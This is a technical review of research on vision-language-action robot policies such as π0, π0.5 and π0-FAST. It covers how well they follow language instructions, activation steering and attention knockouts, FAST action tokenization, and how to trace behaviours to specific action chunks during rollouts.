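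Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, replaced only the object names in the instruction with random nouns, and π0.5 still succeeded in 81.5% of attempts on Goal and 96.6% on Object. When they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, success fell to 11.7% and 64.9%. The verb and the other unchanged words are apparently enough to identify many of the Goal tasks.

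In Grant and colleagues' negation test, π0.5 completed forbidden tasks at least as often as requested ones (96.7% against 86.7%). The demonstrations contain no examples of holding back, so the policy had no chance to learn what "don't" means, and the rest of the instruction still names a familiar task. The result shows only that negation had no effect, and other parts of the instruction may still have influenced the policy's actions.

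The earlier workshop abstract of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* claimed more broadly that vision "completely dominates" language and that success with empty prompts matched the baseline. The current results contradict this for π0.5, and the revised paper concludes that language matters when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. It still describes behaviour as largely invariant to the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 92.6% to 5.8%.

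### Asking for a different object

Replacing the instruction with another valid one avoids giving the policy unfamiliar input. Jiang and colleagues left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object that the robot could see and reach. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot approached or tried to handle each object.

| Policy | Setting | Newly requested object | Original object |
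|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Object | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2 | 94.2 |

Linear probes nevertheless identified the requested object almost perfectly from the activations at the instruction's positions. The new instruction also affected how the policies computed the action. Jiang and colleagues applied each policy's output layer to intermediate activations at every layer and denoising step, and compared the predictions with those for the original instruction. Random sentences generally changed the predictions most, names of other visible objects less, and names of absent objects least. A large change in the predictions is therefore poor evidence that a policy follows instructions.

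Grant and colleagues also swapped object names in π0.5's instructions and recorded where the hand ended up. The name explained 5.7% of the variation in final position on the Object suite and 1.6% on the Goal suite, and neither figure was distinguishable from chance. The Object result is weak evidence because every Object task ends at the same basket, so the hand would finish there whichever object it carried.

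Fang and colleagues built a benchmark for this kind of test, LIBERO-CF, with 50 new but feasible tasks in LIBERO scenes. On average, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of attempts and completed the new task in 13.2%. It completed the original training task in 60.9%.

The familiar object seems to be a large part of the problem. When Fang and colleagues removed it from the Spatial scenes, π0.5's success on the same new instructions rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Removing a wrong option should help any policy somewhat, but the result also shows that π0.5 often could do the new task. In 50 grasps under new instructions, some landed near the requested object and others near the familiar one. The instruction may change the probability of each mode without determining which object the policy reaches for. Repeating the grasps with fixed noise would show which samples switch objects.

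π0.5 can do better elsewhere. *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark designed so that the robot needs the text, tested it in 100 fixed scenes. It lifted the object named in a new instruction 53% of the time, and the object named in the normal instruction 48% of the time. Together with π0.5's high success on LIBERO-Goal, this suggests that the failures on LIBERO-Object come from training data that pair each scene with one task, since the same architecture can follow instructions when a scene is paired with several.

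### The instruction travels through the image positions

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied how instructions reach the action by blocking attention between chosen groups of tokens in every layer. They ran 200 rollouts per suite. The table gives π0.5's success rates in percent.

| Blocked attention | Goal | Spatial | Object | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 |
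| From action tokens to text | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 39.0 |
| Between images and text | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 0.0 |
| Both of these | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 71.5 |
| From action tokens to images | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

π0.5 can't identify the task from the Goal scene alone, yet it performs just as well when its action tokens can't attend to the text. The instruction must therefore reach those tokens through the image positions, which the backbone has already mixed with the text. When Shi and colleagues prevented this mixing, success fell to about the rate of random choice. They conclude that a visual route dominates action generation and limits the role of language, but the Goal results support the interpretation that this route also carries the instruction.

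Blocking both routes should remove the instruction completely, and the results agree well with Fang and colleagues' rollouts without instructions, which gave 10.2% on Goal, 68.2% on Spatial, 56.6% on Object and 71.6% on LIBERO-10.

The LIBERO-10 column shows that a knockout can cause failure for reasons other than missing information. Success was zero when images and text couldn't mix, but 71.5% when the action tokens were also blocked from attending to the text. Removing more information raised success, so missing information can't explain the zero. The text activations had probably become unlike any the expert was trained on, so attending to them hurt performance.

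Jiang and colleagues estimate from attention weights and value vectors that instruction tokens supply 26% to 28% of the input to π0.5's action tokens on LIBERO, and conclude that language contributes weakly. But some of the contribution they assign to images may be information from the instruction that arrived by the same route.

### Restoring the goal without an instruction

Grant and colleagues also tested whether an edit in the backbone could replace the instruction. They swapped the instruction for a string of function words with the same number of tokens, then edited the activations at those positions. In the simplest version, every position receives the same direction u, scaled to the length of its own activation:

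new h = h + ρ · ‖h‖ · u

Here u is a unit vector along the average difference between activations under the true instruction and under the filler, and ρ sets the strength. The table shows how often π0.5 completed the chosen task on LIBERO-Goal.

| Condition | Successes in 150 attempts |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 |
| Filler, activations replaced with those from the true instruction | 137 |
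| Filler, one direction added at layer 2 | 113 |
| Filler, random direction of the same size | 6 |
| Filler, direction from another task | 2 |

This is strong evidence that the instruction's representation selects the task, because the scene is the same for all ten tasks, the controls fail, and the robot has to complete the task, not just move differently.

The edit worked at layers 2 and 5, whereas a pilot at layers 9 and 13 had failed. The attention knockouts suggest that the pilot may have failed because much of the instruction had already moved to the image positions by the middle layers, too early for an edit to the text positions to affect it.

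Other models represent the instruction differently. In SmolVLA, replacing the activations succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts, but adding one shared direction failed in all 150. In GR00T N1.5, adding a separate difference at each position succeeded in 93 of 100. The same method barely helped in OpenVLA-OFT, where 8 of 30 attempts succeeded with it and 6 of 30 without it.

Grant and colleagues computed each edit from rollouts of the same task in the same scene, so the edit restores a goal the policy can already achieve. They didn't test whether an edit could override a competing instruction. This would be worth testing on LIBERO-Object, where naming a different object in the instruction usually doesn't redirect the robot.

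### Rewording the instruction or changing the goal

Robustness benchmarks include language tests, but only some require the robot to do something new. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) rewords the instructions without changing the task. *Libra-VLA* (2026) describes the changes as paraphrases with the same meaning, such as "grasp" for "pick up". According to *See What Matters* (2026), language models rewrote the instructions to add distracting context or alter the reasoning they require. In one failure, the rewritten instruction described the target as a dark-coloured dish, and the policy went for the cookies.

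A policy that ignored language and inferred the task from the scene could score well on many of these changes, so a high score can be misleading. Lee and colleagues, for example, list OpenVLA-OFT at 81.0% on LIBERO-Plus's language category, but in Fang and colleagues' tests it completed only 0.4% of the new tasks and carried out the original task in 78.6% of attempts. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a newer model, ABot-M0, completed 1,289 of 1,537 reworded tasks (83.9%), but cautions that the comparison doesn't demonstrate understanding of all language variations.

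LIBERO-PRO tests reworded instructions separately from instructions that change the goal. In the steering experiments of Gökmen and colleagues, the unedited π0.5 rarely failed when the wording changed but succeeded in only about a quarter of attempts when the goal changed. Grant and colleagues cite even lower results from the original LIBERO-PRO study, where success fell to about zero on every suite when the instructions described untrained tasks. A low score on these changed-goal tests can result from a missing skill or a failure to follow the instruction, so the benchmark should also record which object the robot approaches.

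### Making the instruction count

One remedy exaggerates whatever effect the instruction already has. Fang and colleagues generate one chunk with the instruction and one without it, then extrapolate from the difference:

guided chunk = chunk without + ω · (chunk with - chunk without)

Guidance with ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, multiplies the instruction's effect on the action by 1.5. If the policy produces 0.6 without an instruction and 0.2 with one, the guided action is 0.0. If the instruction already changes the action from 0.6 to the correct -0.6, guidance overshoots to -1.2. This overshoot may be why strong guidance made the robot less accurate.

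The two chunks should start from the same noise, because otherwise the difference between them also contains noise, which guidance amplifies. If both chunks have the same spread, separate noise increases the guided action's standard deviation by 58% at ω = 1.5, while shared noise leaves it unchanged.

On LIBERO-CF, guidance raised π0.5's average success on new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%. When a separately trained model without language supplied the second chunk, success reached 21.7%. The completion rate for the original task fell by much more than success on new tasks rose, from 60.9% to 36.2%, so guidance often stopped the familiar behaviour without producing the requested one.

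Better training data had a larger effect in a small real-robot test. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one common task per scene and zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative. The table shows total successes across four alternative tasks, with ten trials each.

| Demonstrations per alternative task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
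| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

The extra demonstrations teach the policy both the movement and the meaning of the instruction, so this test can't separate the two effects. But it shows that the instruction can affect the policy's actions even when a scene has unequal numbers of demonstrations for each task.

Randomly removing instructions during training, the usual preparation for guidance in image generation, reduced success on new tasks. When Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 this way and used it for both chunks, success on the new Spatial tasks fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, while completion of the original tasks rose from 56.9% to 86.5%. Training without instructions rewards the policy for inferring the task from the scene, which guidance is meant to counteract.

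Other proposals try to strengthen the link between words and actions by changing the training data. CAST, a method by Glossop and colleagues, adds counterfactual language labels to robot datasets, so that similar observations are paired with different instructions and actions. *LA4VLA* pretrains on language and actions without images, so during this stage the model cannot predict actions from the image while ignoring the instruction.

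Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning damages. According to Grant and colleagues, *Breaking Lock-In*, by Huang and colleagues, attributes the loss of flexibility to drift in the visual encoder. Grant and colleagues argue that the problem must arise later, in the action pathway, because their own probes can still decode the prompt. But a probe that identifies the kind of prompt doesn't test whether the visual encoder still represents objects properly. Jiang and colleagues found a change inside the backbone. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's activations at the instruction's positions clustered by the requested object. Afterwards, those in the middle layers clustered mainly by scene, although a probe could still decode the object's name. They don't claim that this change causes the failures.

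## What comparing pi0 with pi0-FAST can show

A policy may ignore its instruction partly because of its action expert. π0's expert starts training with random weights, and gradients from its errors also change the backbone, which has already been pretrained on images and text. Physical Intelligence has also trained π0-FAST, a version without an expert that generates actions as tokens, the way a language model generates text. Comparing the two models looks like a way to test what the flow-matching expert does.

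### Turning a chunk into tokens

The older way to write actions as tokens gives each number in the chunk its own token, usually chosen from 256 bins. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) shows that this fails on fast robots. One second of shirt folding takes 700 tokens, and the commands change so little between control steps that a network can get a low loss by copying the previous command.

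FAST first compresses the chunk. It scales each action coordinate so that nearly all training values lie between -1 and 1. It then uses a discrete cosine transform to rewrite that coordinate's commands as a sum of waves, ranging from a constant to rapid oscillations. Smooth motion needs only a few of these waves, so most coefficients become zero when FAST multiplies them by 10 and rounds them.

Suppose a chunk has four commands and two coordinates. The hand moves through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, while the gripper stays at 1. With the usual scaling of the transform, the coefficients are:

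| | Constant level | Slow change | Faster | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, coefficient | 1.00 | -0.45 | 0.00 | -0.03 |
| Hand, after rounding | 10 | -4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gripper, coefficient | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gripper, after rounding | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FAST lists the numbers for the slowest waves of all coordinates first, which gives 10, 20, -4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Byte-pair encoding, a compression method from language models, then replaces each frequent run of numbers with a single token. If five zeros are such a run, the eight numbers become four tokens. Decoding reverses these steps and returns hand commands of 0.24, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.76, so rounding introduces an error of at most 0.04.

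On the shirt-folding data, FAST needs 53 tokens per second instead of 700. The backbone generates them one at a time, each based on the observation and the earlier tokens. Pertsch and colleagues found that rollouts were more stable when the backbone generated the low-frequency components of the actions first.

### Is it a controlled experiment?

Both models start from the PaliGemma backbone, and Pertsch and colleagues trained the general-purpose π0-FAST on π0's mixture of robot data, but the models differ in most other ways.

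| | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Squared error of the velocity | Error in predicting the next token |
| New weights | Expert with 300 million parameters | No expert; action tokens replace rarely used vocabulary entries |
| How the loss reaches the backbone | Through the expert | Directly |
| Robot state | Continuous numbers, read by the expert | Text, read by the backbone |
| Passes per chunk | 10 through the expert | Usually 30 to 60 through the backbone |
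| Effect of one pass | Revises the whole chunk | Adds one token |
| Order of generation | All commands together | Overall shape first, then detail |
| Randomness | Initial noise | None, unless the policy samples its tokens |

The released files are consistent with this account. Hugging Face's *π0+FAST*, a port of the π0-FAST checkpoint, has 2.92 billion parameters, about as many as PaliGemma alone. In a copy of the company's repository, the tokenizer code (*pi0 / src /openpi /models /tokenizer.py*) writes the robot state into π0-FAST's prompt as text, whereas π0 passes the state to its action expert.

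Pi0 and pi0-FAST differ in so many ways that comparing them means comparing two complete recipes. If one model follows instructions better, any of the differences in the table could be the cause.

### Measured differences

Pertsch and colleagues found that π0 and π0-FAST performed similarly on small datasets. On a larger table-clearing dataset, π0-FAST reached high performance in a third of the training steps π0 needed. The general-purpose π0-FAST matched π0 after training with a fifth of the computing time, and clearly beat a π0 checkpoint trained with equal computation. On DROID tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, π0 often ignored the instruction and scored lower than π0-FAST.

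π0-FAST is much slower to run. It took about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of motion, against 100 for π0. Physical Intelligence (2025) describes the released π0-FAST in similar terms, with somewhat better instruction following at four to five times the cost per call. The delay isn't inherent to tokens, since *FASTer* (2025) speeds up generation by producing them in blocks.

Other results don't all favour the same model. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, repeated the DROID tasks and measured an average score of 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for π0-FAST, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On LIBERO-10, they report 85.2% for π0 and 60.2% for π0-FAST. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) lists the same 85.2% for π0 but 77.0% for π0-FAST, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *RobustVLA* (2025) disturbed the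 inputs of both models, and π0 did better at nearly every strength of disturbance. The paper attributes this to diffusion-based generation, but the two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show that this is the cause.

Two studies used better-matched policies. One, *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), included a flow policy and FAST policies trained on DROID starting from PaliGemma, none of which had π0's robot pretraining. Evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and didn't know which policy they were running. Across 4,284 rollouts of seven policies, the policies with compressed action tokens ranked above those with flow matching.

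Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an Efficient VLA?*, got the opposite order. They attached different action heads to one backbone, trained them on the same data and ran about 1,000 rollouts of each on LIBERO-Plus.

| Action head | Starting weights | Passes | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST tokens | Backbone itself | Many | 57.7 |
| Flow matching | Random | 4 | 77.4 |
| Regression | Random | 4 | 74.8 |
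| Regression | Random | 1 | 72.7 |
| Regression | Copied from the backbone | 1 | 79.8 |

The 20-point gap between FAST and flow matching is far too large to be chance, but the gap between flow matching and four-pass regression could be chance. FAST may have been at a disadvantage, because these chunks had only eight commands, about half a second of DROID data, and Pertsch and colleagues recommend encoding a full second. The tests also differ, because RoboArena's evaluators made up new instructions, whereas LIBERO-Plus mostly changes how familiar tasks look. Token prediction may therefore help a policy interpret a request without helping it carry out a movement it was trained on.

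Copying the backbone's last layers into the regression head added 7.1 points without reducing speed. A head's starting weights can evidently matter more than its loss function, and π0's expert starts from random weights.

### Shielding the backbone from the expert

Driess and colleagues suspected that the untrained expert damages the backbone. During training, the gradient of the velocity loss runs back through the expert's attention to the backbone's keys and values, and changes the weights that produced them. Their remedy, knowledge insulation, blocks this path. At each attention layer, a command token receives

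P_b · sg(V_b) + P_a · V_a

Here V_b and V_a are the values from the backbone and the expert, and P_b and P_a are the attention weights on them. The stop-gradient function sg returns its input unchanged but blocks gradients. It also applies to the backbone's keys, which help determine the attention weights.

The backbone still has to learn about robots, so it trains on FAST tokens and on ordinary image-and-text tasks. The expert learns flow matching at the same time and generates the actions when the robot runs. FAST tokens and noisy commands can't attend to each other, so neither head can copy the other's answer.

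Their ablations separate two factors that π0 and π0-FAST mix together:

| Version | Backbone learns from action tokens | Flow gradient reaches the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | No | Yes |
| Joint training | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge insulation | Yes | No |
| Frozen backbone | No | No |

On clearing a table, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. The insulated model learned as fast as π0-FAST and finished the task in half the time. Driess and colleagues conclude that naively adding an expert harms both training speed and the transfer of knowledge. But the insulated model differs from π0 in its losses and data as well as its gradient path, so the extra token loss may account for much of the 7.5-fold difference.

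Comparing joint training with insulation is cleaner because it can vary the gradient path alone, though the results are less dramatic. The jointly trained policy followed instructions poorly when the robot had to put named objects in a drawer, but well in tests where it had also learned from image-and-text data. On table clearing, it performed well when trained on one kind of robot and completed less of the task when trained on many. The flow gradient therefore seems to hurt performance in some settings, and training on ordinary image-and-text data can offset part of the harm. Small differences are weak evidence, because each policy was tested for only ten episodes per task.

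The format of the robot state doesn't explain the gap between π0 and the insulated model. On table clearing, π0 did worse whether it received the state as text or as continuous numbers.

Freezing the backbone protects it completely, but the policy with a frozen backbone scored 0% at shirt folding. Driess and colleagues argue that a backbone with no robot training lacks the information an expert needs. Freezing can work elsewhere, as in *ScaleVLA* (2026), which trains its flow-matching head on stored backbone features, so no gradient reaches the backbone at that stage.

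According to *openpi (pi0.6 Custom Version)*, a modified copy of the company's repository, the released π0.5 was trained with knowledge insulation, so before any fine-tuning its backbone had learned about actions largely by predicting tokens. Findings about that backbone may not hold for π0, whose backbone learned about actions through the action expert.

### Tools that need tokens

Probes and activation patching work on both models, and researchers have used neuron clamping and COAST with both kinds of action head. Only π0-FAST produces token probabilities. Suppose half the demonstrations hold a coordinate at -1 for four commands and the other half hold it at +1. FAST encodes this constant level as -20 or 20, and an ideal network gives each a probability of 0.5, so one pass reveals both modes. π0's first predicted clean action would be 0, the average of the two, and finding the modes would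 take many noise samples.

However, the probabilities don't show how often the robot takes each route, because Pertsch and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. If 80% of demonstrations went right, a greedy policy would always go right, even though it still gave the other route some probability. For two-armed tasks, they sampled tokens instead because it helped the robot leave its starting position. *TokenPB* (2026) uses token probabilities to let a VLA check its own actions.

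π0 does define a probability density for each finished chunk. Calculating it means tracking how the velocity field spreads or squeezes nearby samples through the whole policy call, and a single velocity still lists no alternatives.

Vocabulary projection, which labels a neuron by the tokens it promotes, also suits π0-FAST better than π0. Häon and colleagues found recognisable word patterns in about the same share of neurons before and after robot training. Action tokens appeared among the labels in every layer, most often in the last. π0's expert has no vocabulary, so its neurons can't be labelled this way. The nearest substitute is multiplying a neuron's vector by the expert's output matrix, which shows roughly how the neuron changes the velocity but doesn't give the neuron a word label.

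Even in π0-FAST, an action token is hard to interpret on its own. In the example, -4 describes the hand because it comes third, but in fourth place it would describe the gripper. Tokens also vary in how many numbers they stand for, so swapping one for another can shift everything after it to the wrong coordinate or wave. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) steers π0-FAST at the token level, where such shifts are a risk. An intervention can also break the output format. If the marker "Action:" is missing, the released tokenizer code returns a chunk of zeros, which an experimenter could mistake for a meaningful change in movement.

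### The same edit in two kinds of pass

Both models run many passes per chunk. In π0, a later denoising step can move a displaced chunk back, whereas π0-FAST can't change a token once it has generated it. If an edit changes the hand's first number from 10 to 11, all four commands rise by 0.05. Later tokens can alter the shape of the motion but can't restore its average, because all the other waves average to zero.

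Lee and colleagues found that the initial noise in π0 shifts the same average. One could therefore compare how much the average varies across π0's noise samples with how much it varies when π0-FAST samples its tokens.

Edits of equal size also don't test the two heads equally. In pi0, a slight change to a velocity slightly changes the action chunk, at least at the last denoising step. In pi0-FAST, under greedy decoding, a slight change to the token scores has no effect until another token becomes the likeliest, and then the action jumps. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports an extreme case in the original OpenVLA, which uses one token per number. Inserting a sparse autoencoder at any layer except the last reduced success to 0%, which Grant and colleagues attribute to small errors selecting the wrong bins.

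π0-FAST makes one measurement easier. A single pass can score every token of a demonstrated chunk, with no noise sample or flow time to choose. But each token's score depends on the true tokens before it. Once these show that the demonstrator went left, the instruction may seem unimportant, just as it can when a nearly clean chunk shows the route to π0.

### Isolating the action head

*DROID Policies in openpi* lists checkpoints for a FAST policy and a π0-style flow policy, both trained on DROID from PaliGemma. Researchers could give both policies the same images and instructions, then probe their backbones for the requested object. This would test more directly for the backbone damage that Driess and colleagues infer from the robot's behaviour. If the flow policy's backbone encodes the object as well as the FAST policy's does, the fault more likely lies in how the action expert uses that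 information.

An insulated model allows a stricter test because it has two heads on one backbone. The experimenter can change the instruction or patch the backbone's image positions, then generate the action both as tokens and by denoising. Both heads receive the same encoded observation, so any difference in their responses must arise during action generation. However, the π0.5 release supports only the flow-matching head.

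Even there, the token head uses the whole backbone, while the expert is much smaller. To isolate the effect of the output method, one would train three experts of equal size on the same insulated backbone, one with flow matching, one with FAST tokens and one with regression. Pan and colleagues built a regression version of π0 by keeping the architecture, setting the initial noise to zero and training the network to output the action directly.

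The three experts should share their data, chunk length, state format and starting weights. The simulator should pause while each one computes, so that slow decoding doesn't count as poor control. In the main test, the instruction would be changed to name a different visible object, and the experimenter would count which object the robot reaches for. This would be repeated over many noise samples for the flow expert, and with both greedy and sampled decoding for the token expert. If the token expert follows more of these instructions, the output method itself affects instruction following. If all three do equally well, repeating the experiment without the stop-gradient would show whether the difference returns when the experts can change the backbone.

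## Which prediction caused a behaviour when actions come in chunks

Flow matching and token prediction both produce whole chunks of actions. When a gripper closes on nothing, the policy may therefore have predicted the command to close it many control steps ago, from an earlier image in which the object may have been somewhere else. To explain the miss, one first has to find the policy call that produced the command.

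### A record for every command

Suppose a policy predicts 16 commands per call, and the robot executes 8 of them, then waits for the next chunk. Let image 9 be the image taken just before command 9, and so on.

| Policy call | Image used | Commands predicted | Commands executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 16 | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 to 24 | 9 to 16 |
| 3 | 17 | 17 to 32 | 17 to 24 |

Command 12 is the fourth command of the second chunk, and the policy produced it from image 9 alone. Image 1 could affect it only indirectly, because the first chunk moved the robot and so changed what image 9 showed. Images 2 to 8 and 10 to 12 had no effect, since the policy never received them. If someone moved the cup after image 9, command 12 could not respond. (A policy that reads the two latest images would also have used image 8.)

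The record for each executed command should therefore contain the policy call, the position in the chunk, the observation and the initial noise. For command 12, these are call 2, position 4, image 9 and the noise drawn for call 2. The call number can't be inferred from the model alone, because the number of commands executed per call can vary for the same model. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists 16 or 25 for π0, depending on the robot. Clock times are useful too, because objects can keep moving while the robot waits.

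The first call also predicted a command 12, which the robot discarded but which is worth saving. If it would have closed the gripper correctly, the mistake arose in the second call, from either the new image or the new noise. Rerunning the second call on image 9 with many noise samples would help show which one caused it.

Human corrections need the same record-keeping. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) indexes each executed command by its chunk and position, and trains on the commands a person gives when taking over. They assume that whether a correction is better than the command it replaces depends only on the observation at the start of the chunk. But a person who takes over at command 12 may be reacting to something that image 9, the observation at the start of that chunk, doesn't show.

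### Long chunks and short ones

Chunk length affects how often a robot misses because it is acting on an old image. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), which introduced ACT, the robot executed each chunk in full. Average success in simulation rose from 1% with single commands to 44% with chunks of 100, then fell slightly at 200 and 400. The paper attributes the fall to slower reactions and to the difficulty of predicting long sequences.

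*Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) tested how disturbances affect the trade-off between consistent motion and quick reactions. Its simulated demonstrator moves along a line and pauses halfway. When no moves failed, executing ten commands per call reproduced the pauses exactly. When 20% of forward moves failed, executing five commands per call was best, and when 40% failed, executing one was best.

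The same trade-off appeared on Push-T with VQ-BeT, a policy that does no denoising. Without disturbances, the policy succeeded 64.0% of the time when it executed whole chunks and 48.9% when it was called at every control step. With the strongest disturbances, the success rates were 13.0% and 29.5%, respectively.

A command's accuracy depends on its position in the chunk as well as the age of the image. *When to Switch* (2026) reports that errors grow toward the end of a chunk. On a simulated benchmark, policies that predicted 40 commands and executed 20 did better than policies that predicted only the 20 they executed.

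Sometimes a behaviour comes from how the robot executes its chunks, not from any single prediction. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, tested two checkpoints of π0.5 on picking cubes from a conveyor belt. The earlier checkpoint did best when the robot executed 5 commands per call (71%), and the later one did best with 15 (67%). The first few commands in each of the later checkpoint's chunks barely moved the robot. When the robot executed only those before calling the model again, the model received almost the same image and predicted the same slow start, so the robot stalled even though each chunk was reasonable by itself.

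*DREAM-Chunk* (2026) measures reactivity by how well the executed command agrees with the first command the policy would generate from the current observation. The same comparison can help check whether a particular command was out of date. For command 12, the experimenter would run the policy on image 12 after the rollout, with many noise samples. If none of the resulting first commands resembles the executed one, the old image is a likely cause.

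### When earlier chunks affect later ones

Several execution schemes use earlier predictions to make the motion smoother. The table shows which images then enter the calculation of command 12.

| Execution scheme | Images used for command 12 |
|---|---|
| New chunk after every 8 commands | 9 |
| Averaging, with a call at every control step | 1 to 12 |
| Choosing among samples at every control step | 12 directly, 1 to 11 through earlier choices |
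| Real-time chunking, with a delay of 3 control steps | 6 directly, 1 through the old chunk |

ACT can call the policy at every control step and average all the predictions for the current command. The weights are

weight = exp(-m · i)

where i is 0 for the oldest prediction, 1 for the next, and so on. With m = 0.1, the prediction from image 1 supplies 14% of command 12 and the prediction from image 12 only 5%. This scheme is easy to analyse because the command is a weighted sum, so each call's share is known exactly. But if the predictions belong to different modes, their average may be an action that cannot work, as with plain regression. Averaging improved ACT's best success rate by 3.3 percentage points.

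Bidirectional Decoding avoids such mixtures by choosing one chunk from a batch of samples. It favours chunks that are close to the previous choice, and chunks that resemble the policy's other samples but differ from those of an undertrained checkpoint. On seven simulated tasks, choosing among 16 samples improved Diffusion Policy's success by 32% relative to executing a single sample, when both methods called the policy at every control step. In the Push-T test without disturbances, it raised VQ-BeT from 48.9% to 54.4%, but executing whole chunks reached 64.0%.

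The selection can hide what the policy would normally do. Suppose the current image makes the policy go left in only 10% of samples, but the previous chunk went left. At least one of 16 samples goes left in 81% of calls, and that sample may then be selected for its score. If so, the robot keeps going left mainly because the previous chunk did. Explaining this requires a record of the previous chunk and of every candidate's noise and score.

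Real-time chunking (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025, *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*) is instead meant to keep the robot moving while the policy computes. Each policy call starts before the old chunk runs out. In the timeline, suppose a call takes three control steps and the robot should switch chunks at command 9. The call must then start from image 6, and its chunk covers commands 6 to 21. By the time the new chunk is ready, the robot has executed commands 6 to 8 from the old one.

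The new chunk therefore has to fit those three commands. At each denoising step, the method compares the predicted clean action with the old chunk and corrects the velocity:

new v = v + g · (old chunk - predicted clean action) · W · ∂(predicted clean action)/∂x

The factor g sets the strength of the correction and has an upper limit. W gives each command a weight, which is 1 for commands 6 to 8, then falls to 0.74 at command 9, 0.24 at command 12 and 0.01 at command 16. Commands 17 to 21 have weight 0 because they lie beyond the old chunk. Command 12 therefore depends both on image 6 and on the first call's prediction for it from image 1. Plain receding-horizon control would have discarded that prediction.

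The last factor in the formula, the derivative, determines how much the old chunk matters. If the image allows only one action, an ideal network predicts that action for every x, so the derivative is zero and the old chunk has no influence. If -1 and +1 are equally common, the derivative is large near the split between them. Noise of 0.3 normally leads to +1, but it leads to -1 if the old chunk contains -1 and the correction has full weight and an upper limit of 5. An ideal policy would therefore use the old chunk mainly to choose among actions that the new image still allows.

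Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking on 12 fast simulated tasks, with 2,048 rollouts per setting. It handled delays better than Bidirectional Decoding, and its success rose steadily as the robot executed fewer commands per call. Averaging did poorly even without a delay. They also ran 480 episodes on real two-armed robots with π0.5. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay did not slow the robots' progress with real-time chunking, but it did slow robots that paused between chunks. With averaging, the added delay made the arms oscillate until they triggered a safety stop.

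Li and colleagues also found that robots did better when the next commands were computed while the robot moved. With ten commands per call on the conveyor task, policies that made the robot wait succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 60% to 75% for the methods that didn't. Each setting had only 15 to 20 trials, and the methods differed in other ways too. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the age of the observation alongside the success rate.

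Real-time chunking makes record-keeping harder because the number of commands executed per call can change with the measured delay. The experimenter has to save that delay, the weights and the previous chunk for every call. The previous chunk may have been fitted to the one before it, so a choice made early in a rollout can carry over into later chunks.

### Replaying a rollout with one change

A record shows which images and noise a command could have depended on. To find out which of them mattered, the experimenter can restore the simulator to its state before an earlier policy call, change one input, and continue with the same noise in later policy calls.

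The saved state has to include everything that affects the future: positions, velocities, the simulator's random numbers, unexecuted commands and any earlier chunk. A replay with no changes should reproduce the original rollout. If it doesn't, the saved state is incomplete or the software isn't deterministic, and the experimenter needs to measure how much outcomes vary without any intervention.

Suppose the gripper misses a cup at command 12. Useful replays include these:

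- Draw new noise for call 2. If the grasp now usually succeeds, the original noise contributed to the miss.
- Give call 2 a corrected version of image 9, without moving the real cup. This tests whether the policy misjudged the cup's position.
- Draw new noise for call 1. This tests whether the first chunk left the hand in a bad place.

Moving the cup itself would be a broader change, because it would alter every later image as well as the physical task.

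As with patching inside one policy call, a result found with shared noise may hold only for that noise, so the experimenter should repeat each pair of rollouts with many sequences of later noise and compare the success rates. If call 1 and call 2 would each cause a miss on their own, changing only one will not prevent it, so some tests should change both.

Feedback makes the size of an effect harder to interpret. Suppose the hand starts at 0, the cup is at 1, and each policy call covers half the remaining distance. Two calls take the hand to 0.5 and then 0.75. If we add 0.2 to the first movement, the hand reaches 0.7. The second call then moves it by only 0.15, because less distance remains. The hand ends at 0.85 instead of 0.75, so the total effect of adding 0.2 is 0.10.

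If the second call had repeated its original movement of 0.25, the hand would have ended at 0.95. The direct effect of the change is therefore 0.20, and the policy's response to the new image contributes -0.10. The experimenter measures the direct effect by replaying the recorded later commands.

The total effect can thus be small even after a large error, if later calls correct it. It can also be larger than the direct effect, as when a slight error knocks the cup over and makes the rest of the task much harder.

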